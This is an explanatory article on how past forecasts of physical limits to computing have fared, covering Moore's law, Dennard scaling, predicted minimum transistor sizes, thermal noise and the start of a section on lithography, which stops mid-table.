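# How past claims that computing had hit physical limits have fared

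## What does it mean for computing to hit a physical limit?

A computer chip is a thin piece of silicon that carries millions or billions of electrical switches, called transistors, and the wires that connect them. Since the 1960s manufacturers have made transistors smaller every few years, and much of the improvement in computers' speed and price has come from this. Engineers and physicists have repeatedly warned that physics would soon stop the shrinking. They said that transistors could not get much smaller, that they would overheat, that the wires would limit performance, or that light could not print finer patterns. Some of these warnings were right, some were wrong, and others were right about one measure while computers kept improving in other ways. Telling these cases apart requires knowing a little about how a chip works and being careful about what "limit" means.

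### Switches and wires

The standard transistor is the MOSFET (metal-oxide-semiconductor field-effect transistor). Two regions, the source and the drain, sit a short distance apart in the silicon. An electrode called the gate lies over the gap between them, separated from the silicon by a very thin insulating layer. A high enough voltage on the gate draws charge into the gap, which lets current flow between source and drain. Without that voltage, the current almost stops. The voltage at which the transistor turns on is called the threshold voltage, and the small current that still flows when it is off is called leakage. Engineers long used the gate length, the distance the gate spans between source and drain, as the measure of a transistor's size. On and off represent 1 and 0, and a few transistors wired together can compare or add digits.

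The wires run in layers of metal above the silicon. *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006) describes a chip generation with seven layers. When a transistor switches, it has to charge or drain its output wire and the gates at the far end, which takes time and energy. The time and energy depend on capacitance, the amount of charge those parts hold at a given voltage. Smaller parts hold less charge, so a smaller transistor switches faster and uses less energy each time. It is also cheaper, because a chipmaker's costs depend largely on area. Moore said the price of finished silicon had been roughly a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business, so fitting twice as many transistors in the same area meant about half the price for each.

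Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, called the shrinking transistor an exception to Murphy's law: "By making things smaller, everything gets better simultaneously." This is unusual in engineering, where a faster design usually needs more power or a cheaper one runs slower.

### What Moore's law is about

Gordon Moore was running research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company, when he published the observation now called Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on one chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but past some point defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. In 1965, that cost was lowest at about 50 components per chip. The lowest-cost number of components had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected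 it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip when the cost per component is lowest. Moore mentions speed only briefly in his paper, in a paragraph on heat, where he notes that smaller structures can run faster for the same power per unit area.

Ten years later the count was close to the forecast, and Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, broke the growth down by source. Chips had grown about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had packed in about 32 times more components per unit of area. Together these explain a factor of 640 out of a total rise of about 65,000, which leaves a factor of roughly 100. Moore credited it to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning mostly the removal of wasted space between components. Little wasted space was left, since the cells in the newest memory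 chips already lay side by side, and Moore thought this source could add at most another factor of four. He therefore expected the doubling time to lengthen to two years by the end of the decade.

This was also a claim about a limit, and it was correct except in its timing. In his 1995 review, Moore found that the slope had changed immediately rather than after five years, because the memory chips he had counted on to keep up the old pace never reached the market.

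In an interview quoted in The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore*, Moore attributed the popular version of his law, a doubling every 18 months, to Dave House, a colleague at Intel. He said House had combined the rising number of transistors with their rising speed to get a figure for computer performance. Anyone who takes Moore's law to be about performance will declare it over when clock speeds stall, even if the component count is still doubling on schedule.

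### Dennard's rules

The speed and power side of the story belongs to Robert Dennard's group at IBM. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor without spoiling it. Reduce every dimension by the same factor, including the thickness of the insulator, reduce the voltages by that factor too, and raise the concentration of impurities in the silicon to match. The electric field inside the device then stays as it was, and the small transistor behaves like a scale model of the large one. The group built devices at two scales, a factor of five apart, and the measured curves matched closely once they had divided the voltages and currents by five. (They put the exactness of the match in current down partly to luck.)

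Industry has usually moved in steps of about 0.7. Iwai (2009), in *Roadmap for 22 nm and beyond*, writes the shrink factor as K, and one ideal step with K = 0.7 looks like this:

| Quantity | Rule | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width, insulator thickness | K | 0.7 |
| Voltage | K | 0.7 |
| Switching delay | K | 0.7 |
| Clock frequency | 1/K | 1.43 |
| Transistors per unit area | 1/K² | 2.04 |
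| Energy per switch | K³ | 0.34 |
| Power per unit area | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the most remarkable. Energy per switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49, or about 0.34, of its previous value. Twice as many transistors, each switching 1.43 times as often on 0.34 of the energy, therefore give off the same heat as before (2.04 × 1.43 × 0.34 ≈ 1). A chipmaker could double the number of transistors and speed them all up without needing better cooling.

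Nobody followed the recipe exactly. Between 1970 and 2000, according to Iwai, gate lengths shrank a hundredfold but supply voltages only tenfold, and designers raised clock frequency a thousandfold. Power per chip rose by a factor of 100,000 while chip area grew only tenfold. Under the recipe, power per unit area would have stayed constant. The National Research Council's *Dennard Scaling and Implications* (2012) gives one reason for the departure: for some years around 1990, supply voltages stayed at 5 volts because the surrounding systems were designed for 5 volts. Dennard and colleagues had also noted that the sharpness with which a transistor turns off does not scale. The resulting leakage helped end this kind of scaling in the mid-2000s.

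### Trends that can end separately

Progress in chips has always consisted of several different improvements. For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster and used less power, so it was easy to speak of these improvements as a single thing.

Process nodes, the generations of chip manufacturing, have names that look like lengths, but the gates in phones with "14 nm" chips measured nearer 34 nanometres, according to SemiWiki. Those phones therefore don't refute a claim that transistors would fail below 20 nanometres. Density, the number of transistors per unit of area, is a different quantity again, and it can grow without any shrinking if manufacturers stack transistors on top of one another.

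Cost per transistor depends on density and on the price of processed silicon. In *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), Chris Mack, a specialist in chip printing, reported that over the previous decade the cost of a given area of silicon had risen about 10 percent a year, while the area of a transistor had fallen about 25 percent a year. Together, these changes made each transistor about 17 percent cheaper each year (1.10 × 0.75 ≈ 0.83). If silicon costs kept rising at that rate but transistor area shrank by less than about 9 percent a year, transistors would become more expensive even as they got smaller.

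Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs per second, stalled in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept climbing. Communication along wires had been falling behind transistor speed from the start. Dennard and colleagues calculated that when a wire shrinks along with everything else, its resistance rises as fast as its capacitance falls, so a signal takes the same time to cross it. The transistors at either end have become faster, so they spend more of their time waiting for signals. Most of the reduction in energy per operation under Dennard's rules comes from lowering the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking every dimension to 0.7 of its former size cuts the energy of a switch only to 0.7 of its former value, not to 0.34.

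The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that the growth in component counts needed Dennard's rules, since a chip with ever more transistors would eventually melt if each transistor's heat output did not fall. That is a fair account of the decades up to about 2005, but it is too strong as a general law. Tom Conte, president of the IEEE Computer Society in 2015, told an interviewer, in remarks HPCwire reprinted, that the industry had continued to get more transistors since 2005, though not much better ones. Losing Dennard's rules changed what designers could do with the extra transistors without stopping the growth in their number.

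### Hard limits far away, soft limits close by

In *Ultra Large Scale Integration and Beyond*, the electrical engineer James Meindl sorted limits by their source into five levels, each of which constrains the ones above it. Fundamental limits, at the bottom, are laws of nature and hold for any device. Material limits come from the properties of silicon or whatever replaces it. Device limits depend on how engineers build the transistor, and circuit limits on how they connect transistors to process information. System limits, at the top, come from the architecture, cooling, timing and size of the whole chip.

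*Future Directions for Low Power Electronics*, a National Academies appendix from the 1990s, gives figures for limits at different levels. At the fundamental level, random thermal motion sets a minimum switching energy of a few kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At the material level, an electron needs about a third of a trillionth of a second to cross a cube of silicon just big enough to hold one volt. At the circuit level, the supply must be at least 50 to 100 millivolts at room temperature, or the circuit can't reliably distinguish zeros from ones. At the system level, an imagined system of a billion logic gates, in a package able to shed 50 watts per square centimetre, had only a small range of workable designs left.

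The most instructive limits are at the device level, where the appendix gives an ordinary transistor a shortest workable channel (the path under the gate) of about 100 nanometres. Changing the pattern of impurities in the silicon reduces that to 50, and putting a gate on both sides of the channel, which nobody yet knew how to manufacture, reduces it to 25. All three are correctly calculated physical limits, but they span a factor of four because each assumes a different transistor. Such limits are best called conditional, because they hold only for a stated material, device design or method. A 2001 release on Meindl's later work, which SpaceNews carried, likewise called the limits above the fundamental level "much less absolute".

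In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), the chip-design researcher Igor Markov calls a limit loose when existing technology is far from it and tight when existing technology is close to it. The minimum energy for erasing a bit was a loose limit. *Status, Challenges, and Frontiers of Silicon CMOS Technology* put it roughly 100,000 times lower than the switching energy of the transistors then in production. The bounds that physicists derive from basic constants are even looser. Markov cites two such calculations, which would let Moore's law continue for 150 and 600 years, whereas the industry's estimate at the time was 10 to 20 years.

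His example of a reasonably tight limit comes from a 1988 result about parallel computing. Processors take up room and signals travel at finite speed, so adding more processors eventually stops helping. If a job takes T steps on one processor, then any number of processors on a flat chip will still need at least on the order of the cube root of T steps. In a solid block, the minimum is on the order of the fourth root. Ignoring constant factors, a million-step job would need at least about 100 steps on the chip and about 32 in the block.

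Limits close enough to matter tend to rest on assumptions that a clever engineer might drop, while the indisputable ones are usually too distant to matter. The speed of light is an exception. It is a fundamental limit, yet according to the National Academies appendix, pulses on the best long wires already travelled at nearly half of it.

### When the limit is money

In July 2016, MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported that making transistors smaller would no longer be economical after 2021, according to the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint forecast of needs and obstacles. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) reported the same forecast and said that density would probably keep rising through stacking. Neither headline mentions cost, so a reader who saw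 only the headlines could easily have thought that transistors were reaching a physical limit.

Moore had anticipated this. In 1995 he reported that a typical piece of factory equipment had cost about $12,000 in 1968 and would soon cost $12 million, and he had come to think that "financial realities" would determine the pace of progress. Kyu's *Semiconductor Technology Roadmaps* cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and puts that cost at $14 billion in 2015.

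Physics still contributes to an economic limit, since finer features need more expensive machines. Semiconductor Digest compares the situation to Concorde, because airliners can fly faster than sound but the industry settled on slower flight. An economic limit like this moves when customers decide to pay more, unlike a physical limit such as the speed of light.

### Scoring a claim

A warning that "chips are approaching their limits" can never turn out false. To be scored, a claim must state a quantity, a threshold that the quantity will not cross, a date, and its assumptions about materials, designs and methods. It also helps to know whether the author meant a single laboratory device or a product on sale, because the two can be years apart. The claim then gets one of five verdicts.

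- Passed: engineers crossed the threshold on the terms that the claim set.
- Held: the date has come, nobody has crossed the threshold, and no other route has made up for it.
- Held but bypassed: the threshold stands on the claim's own terms, but computing kept improving through another quantity, material or method.
- Not yet due: the date still lies ahead.
- Untestable: the claim lacks a clear quantity, threshold or date, so no outcome could count against it.

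Suppose an engineer had written in 1980 that aluminium wires narrower than one micrometre would burn out within months, and that chips would therefore stop getting denser by 1990. The quantity in this claim is the width of aluminium wires in working chips, the threshold is one micrometre, and the date is 1990. The assumptions are that chips keep using aluminium wires and the currents of 1980, and that density depends on the width of the wires.

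If by 1990 several firms were selling chips with 0.8-micrometre aluminium wires that lasted for years, the claim was passed. If the thin wires burned out, nobody found a substitute and density stopped rising, it held. If the engineer had written 2040, the claim would not yet be due, and if the engineer had written only that wiring would one day become a serious problem, it would be untestable. If the aluminium wires burned out as predicted but manufacturers switched to copper, the claim held but was bypassed. The engineer would have been right about aluminium but wrong about chips, and anyone who had cancelled a factory because of the claim would have made a mistake.

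## How small did researchers say transistors could get?

One of the earliest proposed limits on transistor size dates from 1961, four years before Moore published his observation about component counts. Two engineers at the Radio Corporation of America, Wallmark and Marcus (1961), presented *Maximum packing density and minimum size of semiconductor devices* at a conference that year. They said that for the devices themselves "the end of the road to smaller size has already been reached". Researchers later put the limit at 1 micrometre (µm, a thousandth of a millimetre), 0.1 µm, 40 nanometres and 5 nanometres. Most of these limits rested on real physics, but they differ in whether any of their assumptions later failed to hold, and in which ones did.

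### Ten micrometres

*Minimum Size and Maximum Packing Density of Nonredundant Semiconductor Devices* (Wallmark and Marcus, 1962), the full version of the 1961 argument, put the smallest practical device at a cube about 10 µm on a side. Many existing transistors had active regions only two to five times that size. Fabrication methods could cut only so finely, and packing devices closer together concentrates their heat. Cosmic rays can knock atoms out of place or leave a trail of stray charge, which matters more in a smaller device. Manufacturers also add impurity atoms, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts. They cannot place these atoms one at a time, so the number varies by chance between supposedly identical devices.

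Random variation in the number of dopant atoms looked serious because it becomes proportionally larger as components shrink. A random count of N atoms typically varies by about √N. At 10¹⁵ dopants per cubic centimetre, a 10 µm cube contains a million of them, and the count varies by 0.1 percent. A 1 µm cube contains a thousand, and the count varies by about 3 percent. Among 100,000 components, a few will deviate by several times that much, and Wallmark and Marcus needed every one to work. Their computer had to run for a month between failures with no spare parts, so the average component could fail only once in about 8,000 years.

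The word "nonredundant" in the title refers to that requirement, which makes the limit conditional. The two engineers said so, and recommended redundancy as a way around it. Their limit also left more room for progress than the phrase about the end of the road suggests. A chart in Electronics World's *Microelectronics Circa 1963* (1963), based on their work, shows the limit at about 10¹³ parts per cubic foot. According to the accompanying article, the newest integrated circuits had a little over a million parts in the same space. Equipment could still become millions of times denser, because most of its volume was packaging and wiring.

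The *List of semiconductor scale examples* includes a Fairchild transistor with a 5 µm channel in 1965 and an IBM one with a 1 µm channel in 1972. The channel is only part of a transistor, so these dates don't show when a whole transistor first fitted inside the cube. Whole transistors certainly fitted by 2004. A chart by Iwai shows an Intel memory cell from that year with six transistors in 0.57 square micrometres, so each took up about a thousandth of the area of one face of the cube.

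Two things had changed. Under Dennard's rules, the concentration of dopants rises as a transistor shrinks, so the number of dopant atoms falls more slowly than the transistor's volume. Memory designers also did adopt redundancy. *MOSFET Scaling*, a memoir by Dennard's IBM colleague Critchlow (1999), describes how spare rows and columns of cells let a chip work despite defects.

### How close can the source and drain be?

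Moore prompted the next calculation. Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, was studying tunnelling, a quantum effect that lets electrons pass through a thin insulating layer. Mead told Rachel Courtland in *Q&A*, an IEEE Spectrum interview, that Moore had asked him whether tunnelling limits how small a transistor can be, and then what the limit was. Mead worked out the answer with a graduate student, Bruce Hoeneisen.

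Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental limitations in microelectronics*, started from the space between source and drain. Around each of the two lies a depletion region, a zone that the local electric field has swept clear of mobile charge. If the two regions touch, current can run from source to drain whatever the gate does, a failure known as punch-through. The channel therefore has to be about twice as long as one depletion region is wide. That width is

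W = √(2ε(V + φ)/qC)

where ε is the permittivity of silicon (a measure of how it responds to an electric field), V is the supply voltage, φ is the voltage that the junction produces by itself (about 1 volt here), q is the charge of an electron and C is the number of dopants per unit volume. At 2 volts and 2.7 × 10¹⁷ dopants per cubic centimetre, W comes to 0.12 µm and the shortest channel to 0.24 µm.

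Adding dopants makes W smaller, but the gate then needs a stronger field across the insulator beneath it to switch the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the insulator. A thinner insulator gives the gate more control, but Hoeneisen and Mead put the minimum thickness at 50 ångströms, or 5 nanometres. Insulator breakdown and punch-through together therefore set the minimum transistor size. Hoeneisen and Mead judged random variation in dopant counts, which had worried Wallmark and Marcus, to be a less severe constraint.

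A minimum-size channel would be about a tenth as long as the shortest then in use, but people cite different figures from this work. Mead remembered the answer as 150 nanometres, roughly a hundred times smaller than anybody had thought possible. Critchlow cites a 2-volt transistor from the same paper with a 0.4 µm channel and a 14-nanometre insulator. A size limit is hard to interpret without the voltage and doping it assumes.

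Chipmakers made transistors smaller than Hoeneisen and Mead's 0.24 µm minimum in the 1990s. In early 1999 Critchlow described chips in development and early manufacture that ran at 1.8 volts, with channels under 0.15 µm and insulators about 4 nanometres thick. These chips used flat silicon transistors with silicon dioxide insulators, the design to which Hoeneisen and Mead had restricted their result. Their formula was right, but engineers learned to grow better thin insulators, which let them use more dopants than Hoeneisen and Mead had allowed for. *MOS Scaling* (1998), by the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr, includes a simulation of a transistor with 7 × 10¹⁷ dopants per cubic centimetre. With that value, and 2 volts as before, the formula gives 0.15 µm. Lowering the voltage to 1.8 volts without changing the doping gives 0.23 µm.

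Chips passed their other limits too. Insulators reached a thickness of 1.2 nanometres in 2003, a quarter of the predicted minimum. They had put the maximum density at 10⁷ to 10⁸ transistors per square centimetre. The Intel memory cell of 2004 works out at about 10⁹, and an experimental cell of 0.1 square micrometres, which Iwai dates to 2008, works out at 6 × 10⁹.

Hoeneisen and Mead underestimated how small transistors could get, but they also overestimated how quickly manufacturers would shrink them. They thought growth would bring the industry to their calculated limit within a decade, by about 1982. According to Critchlow, products resembling IBM's 1 µm test transistor of 1972 arrived only in the mid-to-late 1980s.

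One of their numbers, a lowest bound of about 0.02 µm (20 nanometres) on channel length, has held up much better. Even with the supply voltage at zero, the formula gives a channel that short only with about fifty times the doping in their 2-volt example. Gates in production were about 32 nanometres long in 2007, and gates in phones with "14 nm" chips measured about 34 nanometres some eight years later. After four decades, gate lengths were shrinking more slowly and were within a factor of two of the 1972 bound.

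### From one micrometre to a tenth

In *Physical Limits of Silicon CMOS*, researchers at the French laboratory CEA-LETI listed earlier predictions that transistors would stop shrinking at 1 micrometre, then 100 nanometres, then 10 nanometres, and said that all had so far proved wrong. (CMOS is the standard way of building chips from pairs of complementary MOSFETs.) Their verdict on the 10-nanometre limit was generous, because production gates were at 32 nanometres in 2007 and only laboratory transistors could have beaten it.

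Voltage caused much of the trouble at 1 µm. Chipmakers kept the supply at 5 volts for at least fifteen years while they shrank everything else, so the electric field along the channel kept rising. Electrons picked up enough energy to damage the transistor, and Critchlow puts the resulting limit at channel lengths of about 1 to 1.5 µm. Engineers then made the doping near the drain more gradual, which spread out the field and allowed 5-volt transistors to shrink to about 0.6 µm. After that, they lowered the voltage to 3.3, then 2.5, then 1.8 volts.

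Engineers were even further off about how thin the insulator could be. When Dennard presented IBM's small transistor at a conference in 1972 and mentioned that it needed an insulator 200 ångströms thick, people in the audience laughed. Many engineers at the time thought 1,000 ångströms was close to the practical limit.

By 1998 researchers were worried about tunnelling, and their argument was far more precise. Thompson and colleagues observed that Intel's channels had stayed roughly 45 times as long as the insulator was thick for about twenty years. The gate needs a thinner insulator to control a shorter channel. They placed the limit for silicon dioxide at the thickness where the current tunnelling through it equals the ordinary leakage from source to drain, which was 1.6 nanometres for a 1-volt transistor with a 0.1 µm gate.

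From this they derived a shortest channel of 0.06 µm. The source and drain must each extend 0.015 to 0.020 µm under the gate, or resistance degrades the transistor, so they put the shortest gate at 0.10 µm. They expected the industry to reach these limits in 2002.

Gates kept shrinking. The roadmap published in 2001 lists a physical gate length of 65 nanometres for that year, with silicon dioxide still in place. The 1.6-nanometre figure was closer to the truth, because it depended on how much leakage designers would tolerate, and they tolerated somewhat more. IEEE Spectrum (2007) reports that the insulator stopped thinning at 1.2 nanometres, about five atoms, with the generation that entered production in 2003. In *Gate Dielectric Metrology Using Advanced TEM Techniques*, Muller, Baumann and colleagues at Bell Labs had correctly forecast that the layer would be five silicon atoms thick in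 2003 if the industry still used silicon dioxide, down from fifteen in 1997. They added that at least two of the five would lie at the surfaces of the layer, where the material does not behave like ordinary oxide.

### The red brick wall

The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS), the industry's joint roadmap, had tables of what each coming generation of chips would need. Contributors coloured a cell red when nobody knew a manufacturable way to meet the requirement. The 1999 edition had so many red cells around the 100-nanometre generation that people spoke of a "red brick wall" that could block further shrinking by 2005. The 2001 edition said chipmakers were progressing so fast that they might hit the wall as early as 2003.

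The 2001 edition, the work of 839 experts, distinguished red values that the industry would probably reach, perhaps late, from those it would never reach, either because a workaround would make them irrelevant or because progress would end. A red value therefore did not necessarily mean that progress would stop. The likely solutions the edition named were new insulating materials, which might be necessary by around 2005, and transistors with two gates or a fin shape, which might enter manufacturing by about 2007.

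The 90-nanometre generation entered production in 2003 and the 65-nanometre generation followed, both with flat transistors and silicon dioxide. The industry was therefore two generations past the red brick wall before it needed the first of the new materials. Chips did not stall at 100 nanometres by 2005. But the contributors had written only that they "could", and had made an exception for breakthroughs, so almost no outcome would have counted against their claim.

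NISTEP, a Japanese government institute for science policy, wrote that semiconductor research had repeatedly overcome expected limits. In the same analysis, it noted growing agreement that heat had become the main obstacle.

### Thermal noise

In *End of Moore's law* (2002), Laszlo Kish, a physicist at Texas A&M University, argued that thermal noise could abruptly break the trend within six to eight years, or earlier. Dumé (2002), in *Noise threatens Moore's Law*, reported that the problem would start at around 40 nanometres. Transistors at the time measured about 100 nanometres.

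Heat keeps electrons in random motion, so the voltage on any small part of a circuit fluctuates. The typical size of this noise is √(kT/C), where C is now the capacitance of that part. If the capacitance falls to a quarter, the noise doubles. Shrinking a transistor reduces its capacitance, and designers were also lowering the supply voltage to limit heat, so the signal was falling while the noise rose. Eventually a random fluctuation would be large enough to be mistaken for a signal and flip a bit.

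A rough calculation shows why the break would be abrupt. The chance that noise exceeds a safety margin of M times its typical size is about e^(−M²/2). For a chip with a billion transistors, each exposed to noise a billion times a second, lowering the margin from 12 to 10 raises the error rate from about one false flip in 600,000 years to about 6,000 a year.

This did not happen on schedule. Intel released its 45-nanometre generation in 2007, with gates of about 32 nanometres, and transistor density kept rising through 2010. In May 2005, *Why did Intel fail with 60 nanometers?* (Kish and Li, 2005) presented Intel's supposed failure at 65 nanometres as a sign that miniaturisation was near saturation. By October 2007, 65-nanometre chips were common.

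Kish was right that size, speed and voltage could not all continue on their trends. The argument assumed that clock speeds would keep rising. A faster clock gives noise more chances per second to flip a bit, but on the figures above, ten times as many chances call for less than 2 percent more margin. Clock speed matters because faster switching gives off more heat, which pushes designers to lower the voltage, and a lower voltage reduces the margin. According to Dumé, Kish saw only one way to avoid the false flips, which was to stop increasing density. The industry found another. Clock speeds levelled off near 3 gigahertz, and by 2008 the roadmap had supply voltages staying at 0.9 volts or more for the next ten years. Heat and leakage forced those changes, not flipped bits, but the changes also kept the noise margin wide enough for transistors to go on shrinking.

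### The smallest possible switch

Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues (2003), in *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, tried to avoid assumptions about materials. They considered any switch that stores a bit by holding an electron in one of two wells separated by an energy barrier. If the barrier is too low, heat pushes the electron over it, and if it is too thin, the electron tunnels through, so a 0 can't be told from a 1.

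The lowest usable barrier has an energy E of kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle then gives a minimum width of about ħ/√(2mE), where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and m is the mass of the electron. That is about 1.5 nanometres, a sixth of the length of the shortest gate on the 2001 roadmap. The same principle gives a minimum switching time of about 0.04 trillionths of a second.

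But a chip packed with such switches, all running at full speed, would give off several million watts per square centimetre, compared with about 6,000 for the surface of the sun. The best cooling experiment that Zhirnov and colleagues cite removed 790 watts per square centimetre from silicon, and they thought a few hundred was practical for a working chip. The heat produced per unit area is the number of switches in that area, times their frequency, times the energy of each operation, and it cannot exceed what the cooling removes. Heat therefore limits the chip long before size does, and designers then have to trade density against speed.

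Of all the arguments from this period, this one has held up best. No product has come near 1.5 nanometres, so the size limit remains untested. They expected the trade-off near the end of the roadmap, around 2016, but clock speeds stalled about ten years earlier while transistor counts kept growing. They were less persuasive on parallel computing, which they discounted because the additional switches obey the same limits. The switches do, but chips with many slower processors still delivered more computing.

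Some forecasters did not give a specific size. Iwai (1999), in *CMOS technology-year 2010 and beyond*, expected severe technical and economic problems early in the new century, a claim too vague to check against what happened. In 2009, Iwai predicted that the limit would come at a gate length of around 5 nanometres, because of the total leakage across a chip. One passage in the 2009 paper dates this to 2020–2030, but the abstract puts it 20 to 30 years away, which means 2029 at the earliest.

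| Claim | Mechanism | Threshold | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallmark and Marcus, 1962 | Dopant statistics, cosmic rays, heat, fabrication | Device 10 µm across | Already close | Passed |
| Hoeneisen and Mead, 1972 | Punch-through, insulator breakdown | 0.24 µm channel at 2 volts | By about 1982 | Passed in the 1990s |
| The 1 µm barrier | High fields at 5 volts | Channel of 1–1.5 µm | 1980s | Passed |
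| Thompson and colleagues, 1998 | Off-state leakage | 0.10 µm gate | 2002 | Passed by 2001 |
| Thompson and colleagues, 1998 | Tunnelling | 1.6 nm of silicon dioxide | 2002 | Passed, but thinning stopped at 1.2 nm |
| ITRS, 1999 and 2001 | No known manufacturing solutions | 100 nm generation | 2005, then 2003 | Passed |
| Kish, 2002 | Thermal noise | About 40 nm | 2008–2010 | Passed, with clock and voltage levelling off |
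| Zhirnov and colleagues, 2003 | Heat removal | Density and speed cannot both keep rising | About 2016 | Held but bypassed |
| Zhirnov and colleagues, 2003 | Thermal energy, uncertainty principle | 1.5 nm switch | None | Not yet due |
| Iwai, 2009 | Off-state leakage | 5 nm gate | 2020–2030 or later | Not yet due |

### How new transistors removed old assumptions

Silicon dioxide did reach a physical limit as an insulator. A layer about 0.7 nanometres thick, or four silicon atoms, no longer insulates properly, and leakage had become intolerable well before layers got that thin. Engineers got round this limit by using other insulating materials.

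How strongly the gate controls the channel depends on k/t, where t is the insulator's thickness and k is its dielectric constant, a measure of how strongly it passes on the gate's influence. Tunnelling depends mainly on t and rises steeply as t shrinks. Silicon dioxide has a k of 3.9. A 5-nanometre layer of a material with a k of 20 gives the gate as much control over the channel as 1 nanometre of silicon dioxide, with far less tunnelling. Engineers call such materials high-k insulators.

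Thompson and colleagues had already raised the possibility of replacing the silicon dioxide insulator in 1998, but were not confident it would work. Nearly all the candidates needed a buffer layer of silicon dioxide underneath, which used up much of the gain. They also needed a metal gate instead of the usual silicon one, and in simulations the obvious metal, tungsten, made short transistors leak more. Silicon nitride, the candidate closest to being ready, would gain only 0.3 nanometres. Intel solved these problems with a hafnium-based insulator and new metal gates, which it brought to market in 2007 in its 45-nanometre Penryn processors. In the laboratory, Iwai and colleagues made a working transistor with a lanthanum oxide insulator equivalent to 0.37 nanometres of silicon dioxide.

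The fin-shaped transistor removed a different assumption, that the gate sits only on top of the silicon. In a flat transistor, the gate controls the silicon just beneath it well, but current can leak through the silicon deeper down. Hoeneisen and Mead could hold back that leakage only with dopants, which is why C appears in their formula. In a fin transistor, the channel is a thin upright wall of silicon with the gate wrapped over three sides. No part of the silicon is far from the gate, so current has no deep path to leak through. The channel also needs few or no dopants, which largely eliminates the random variation in dopant counts that worried Wallmark and Marcus.

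A very thin flat film of silicon would do the same job, but it must be thinner than about a third of the gate length. Films under about 4 nanometres thick carry current poorly, so this design becomes difficult for gates shorter than roughly 12 nanometres. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan, a fin can be thicker than such a film, but its three-dimensional shape makes its dimensions hard to control. Intel put fins into production in 2012 with its 22-nanometre generation.

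In gate-all-around transistors, which Samsung began to produce in 2022, the gate completely surrounds a channel made of a wire or thin sheet of silicon. In 2009 Iwai had called the wire version the ultimate structure for transistors of this kind. None of these designs can prevent electrons from tunnelling straight from source to drain once the channel is only a few nanometres long. That limit depends much less on the shape of the device or the choice of insulator than the earlier ones did.

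### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Researchers also overestimated how far transistors would shrink, and the 2001 roadmap is the best example. It projected that the physical gate length would fall from 65 nanometres in 2001 to 25 in 2007, 18 in 2010, 13 in 2013 and 9 in 2016, the year of what it called the 22-nanometre node. The roadmap acknowledged that 9 nanometres challenged the most optimistic projections for the technology. Zhirnov and colleagues, among others, still used that figure as a reference point, comparing their ideal switch with it.

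By its 2008 update, the roadmap had raised its gate lengths to 32 nanometres for 2007, 24 for 2010 and 18 for 2013. Iwai explains that even the most advanced companies had been unable to keep up with the predicted pace. He expected further delay because every chipmaker except Intel had cut its research spending heavily in the recession. Even the revised figures were too low. The "14 nm" generation had 34-nanometre gates, nearly four times as long as the 2001 roadmap had forecast for 2016.

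The way the contributors drew up the tables helps explain the miss. ITRS says its top-level targets were based partly on the economic case for keeping up the historical rate of progress, and served to offset the caution of the specialist groups. The long-term gate lengths show what that trend required, shrinking to about 0.7 times their previous value every three years. The contributors warned readers against treating any number in the tables as certain.

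The roadmap also forecast new designs too early. It forecast fins for around 2007, five years before Intel shipped them. The 2007 edition forecast that germanium or gallium arsenide would replace silicon in the channel from the 22-nanometre node, but Intel's 22-nanometre chips kept silicon. Those chips still reached the market four years before the 2001 roadmap's date for a node of that name, because node names no longer tracked gate length.

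## How did forecasts that light could not print smaller chips fare?

Chipmakers can make transistors only as small as they can print them. They print by lithography, in which a machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. A lens focuses a reduced image of the pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive film called resist. Developing the resist exposes the wafer in the shape of the pattern, so that chipmakers can etch those areas or deposit new material on them. They then repeat the process with other masks, 30 or more for the chips of 2008, according to *FAB Expectations*, an article from SPIE, the international optics society.

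Making chips with light is cheap because each exposure prints millions of features. But light blurs fine details, and since the 1970s experts have repeatedly predicted that it would soon be unable to print smaller circuits.

### Why light blurs a fine pattern

Light spreads out when it passes through a narrow opening, an effect called diffraction. The finer the pattern on the mask, the wider the angle at which the light leaves it. A lens collects light only up to a certain angle, and any light that misses the lens takes detail with it. The smallest pattern a machine can print is

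half-pitch = k₁λ/NA

where the half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern and λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It equals n sin θ, where θ is half the angle of the cone and n is the refractive index of whatever lies between lens and wafer (1 for air). The factor k₁ covers everything else, including the mask, the lighting and the resist.

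For a single exposure, k₁ can't go below 0.25. A mask with evenly spaced lines splits the light into beams, and at least two of them must pass through the lens to reproduce the lines. On the scale used for NA, neighbouring beams are λ/p apart, where p is the pitch, the distance from the centre of one line to the centre of the next. The lens accepts beams from −NA to +NA, so two can pass only if λ/p is at most 2NA. The finest pitch is therefore λ/(2NA), which makes the half-pitch 0.25λ/NA. With an ordinary mask, anything finer comes out as uniform grey.

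The first three rows below use figures from *Marching of the microlithography horses*, a 2007 history by Lin, an engineer at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. The last three show the theoretical minimum.

| Machine | λ (nm) | NA | k₁ | Half-pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
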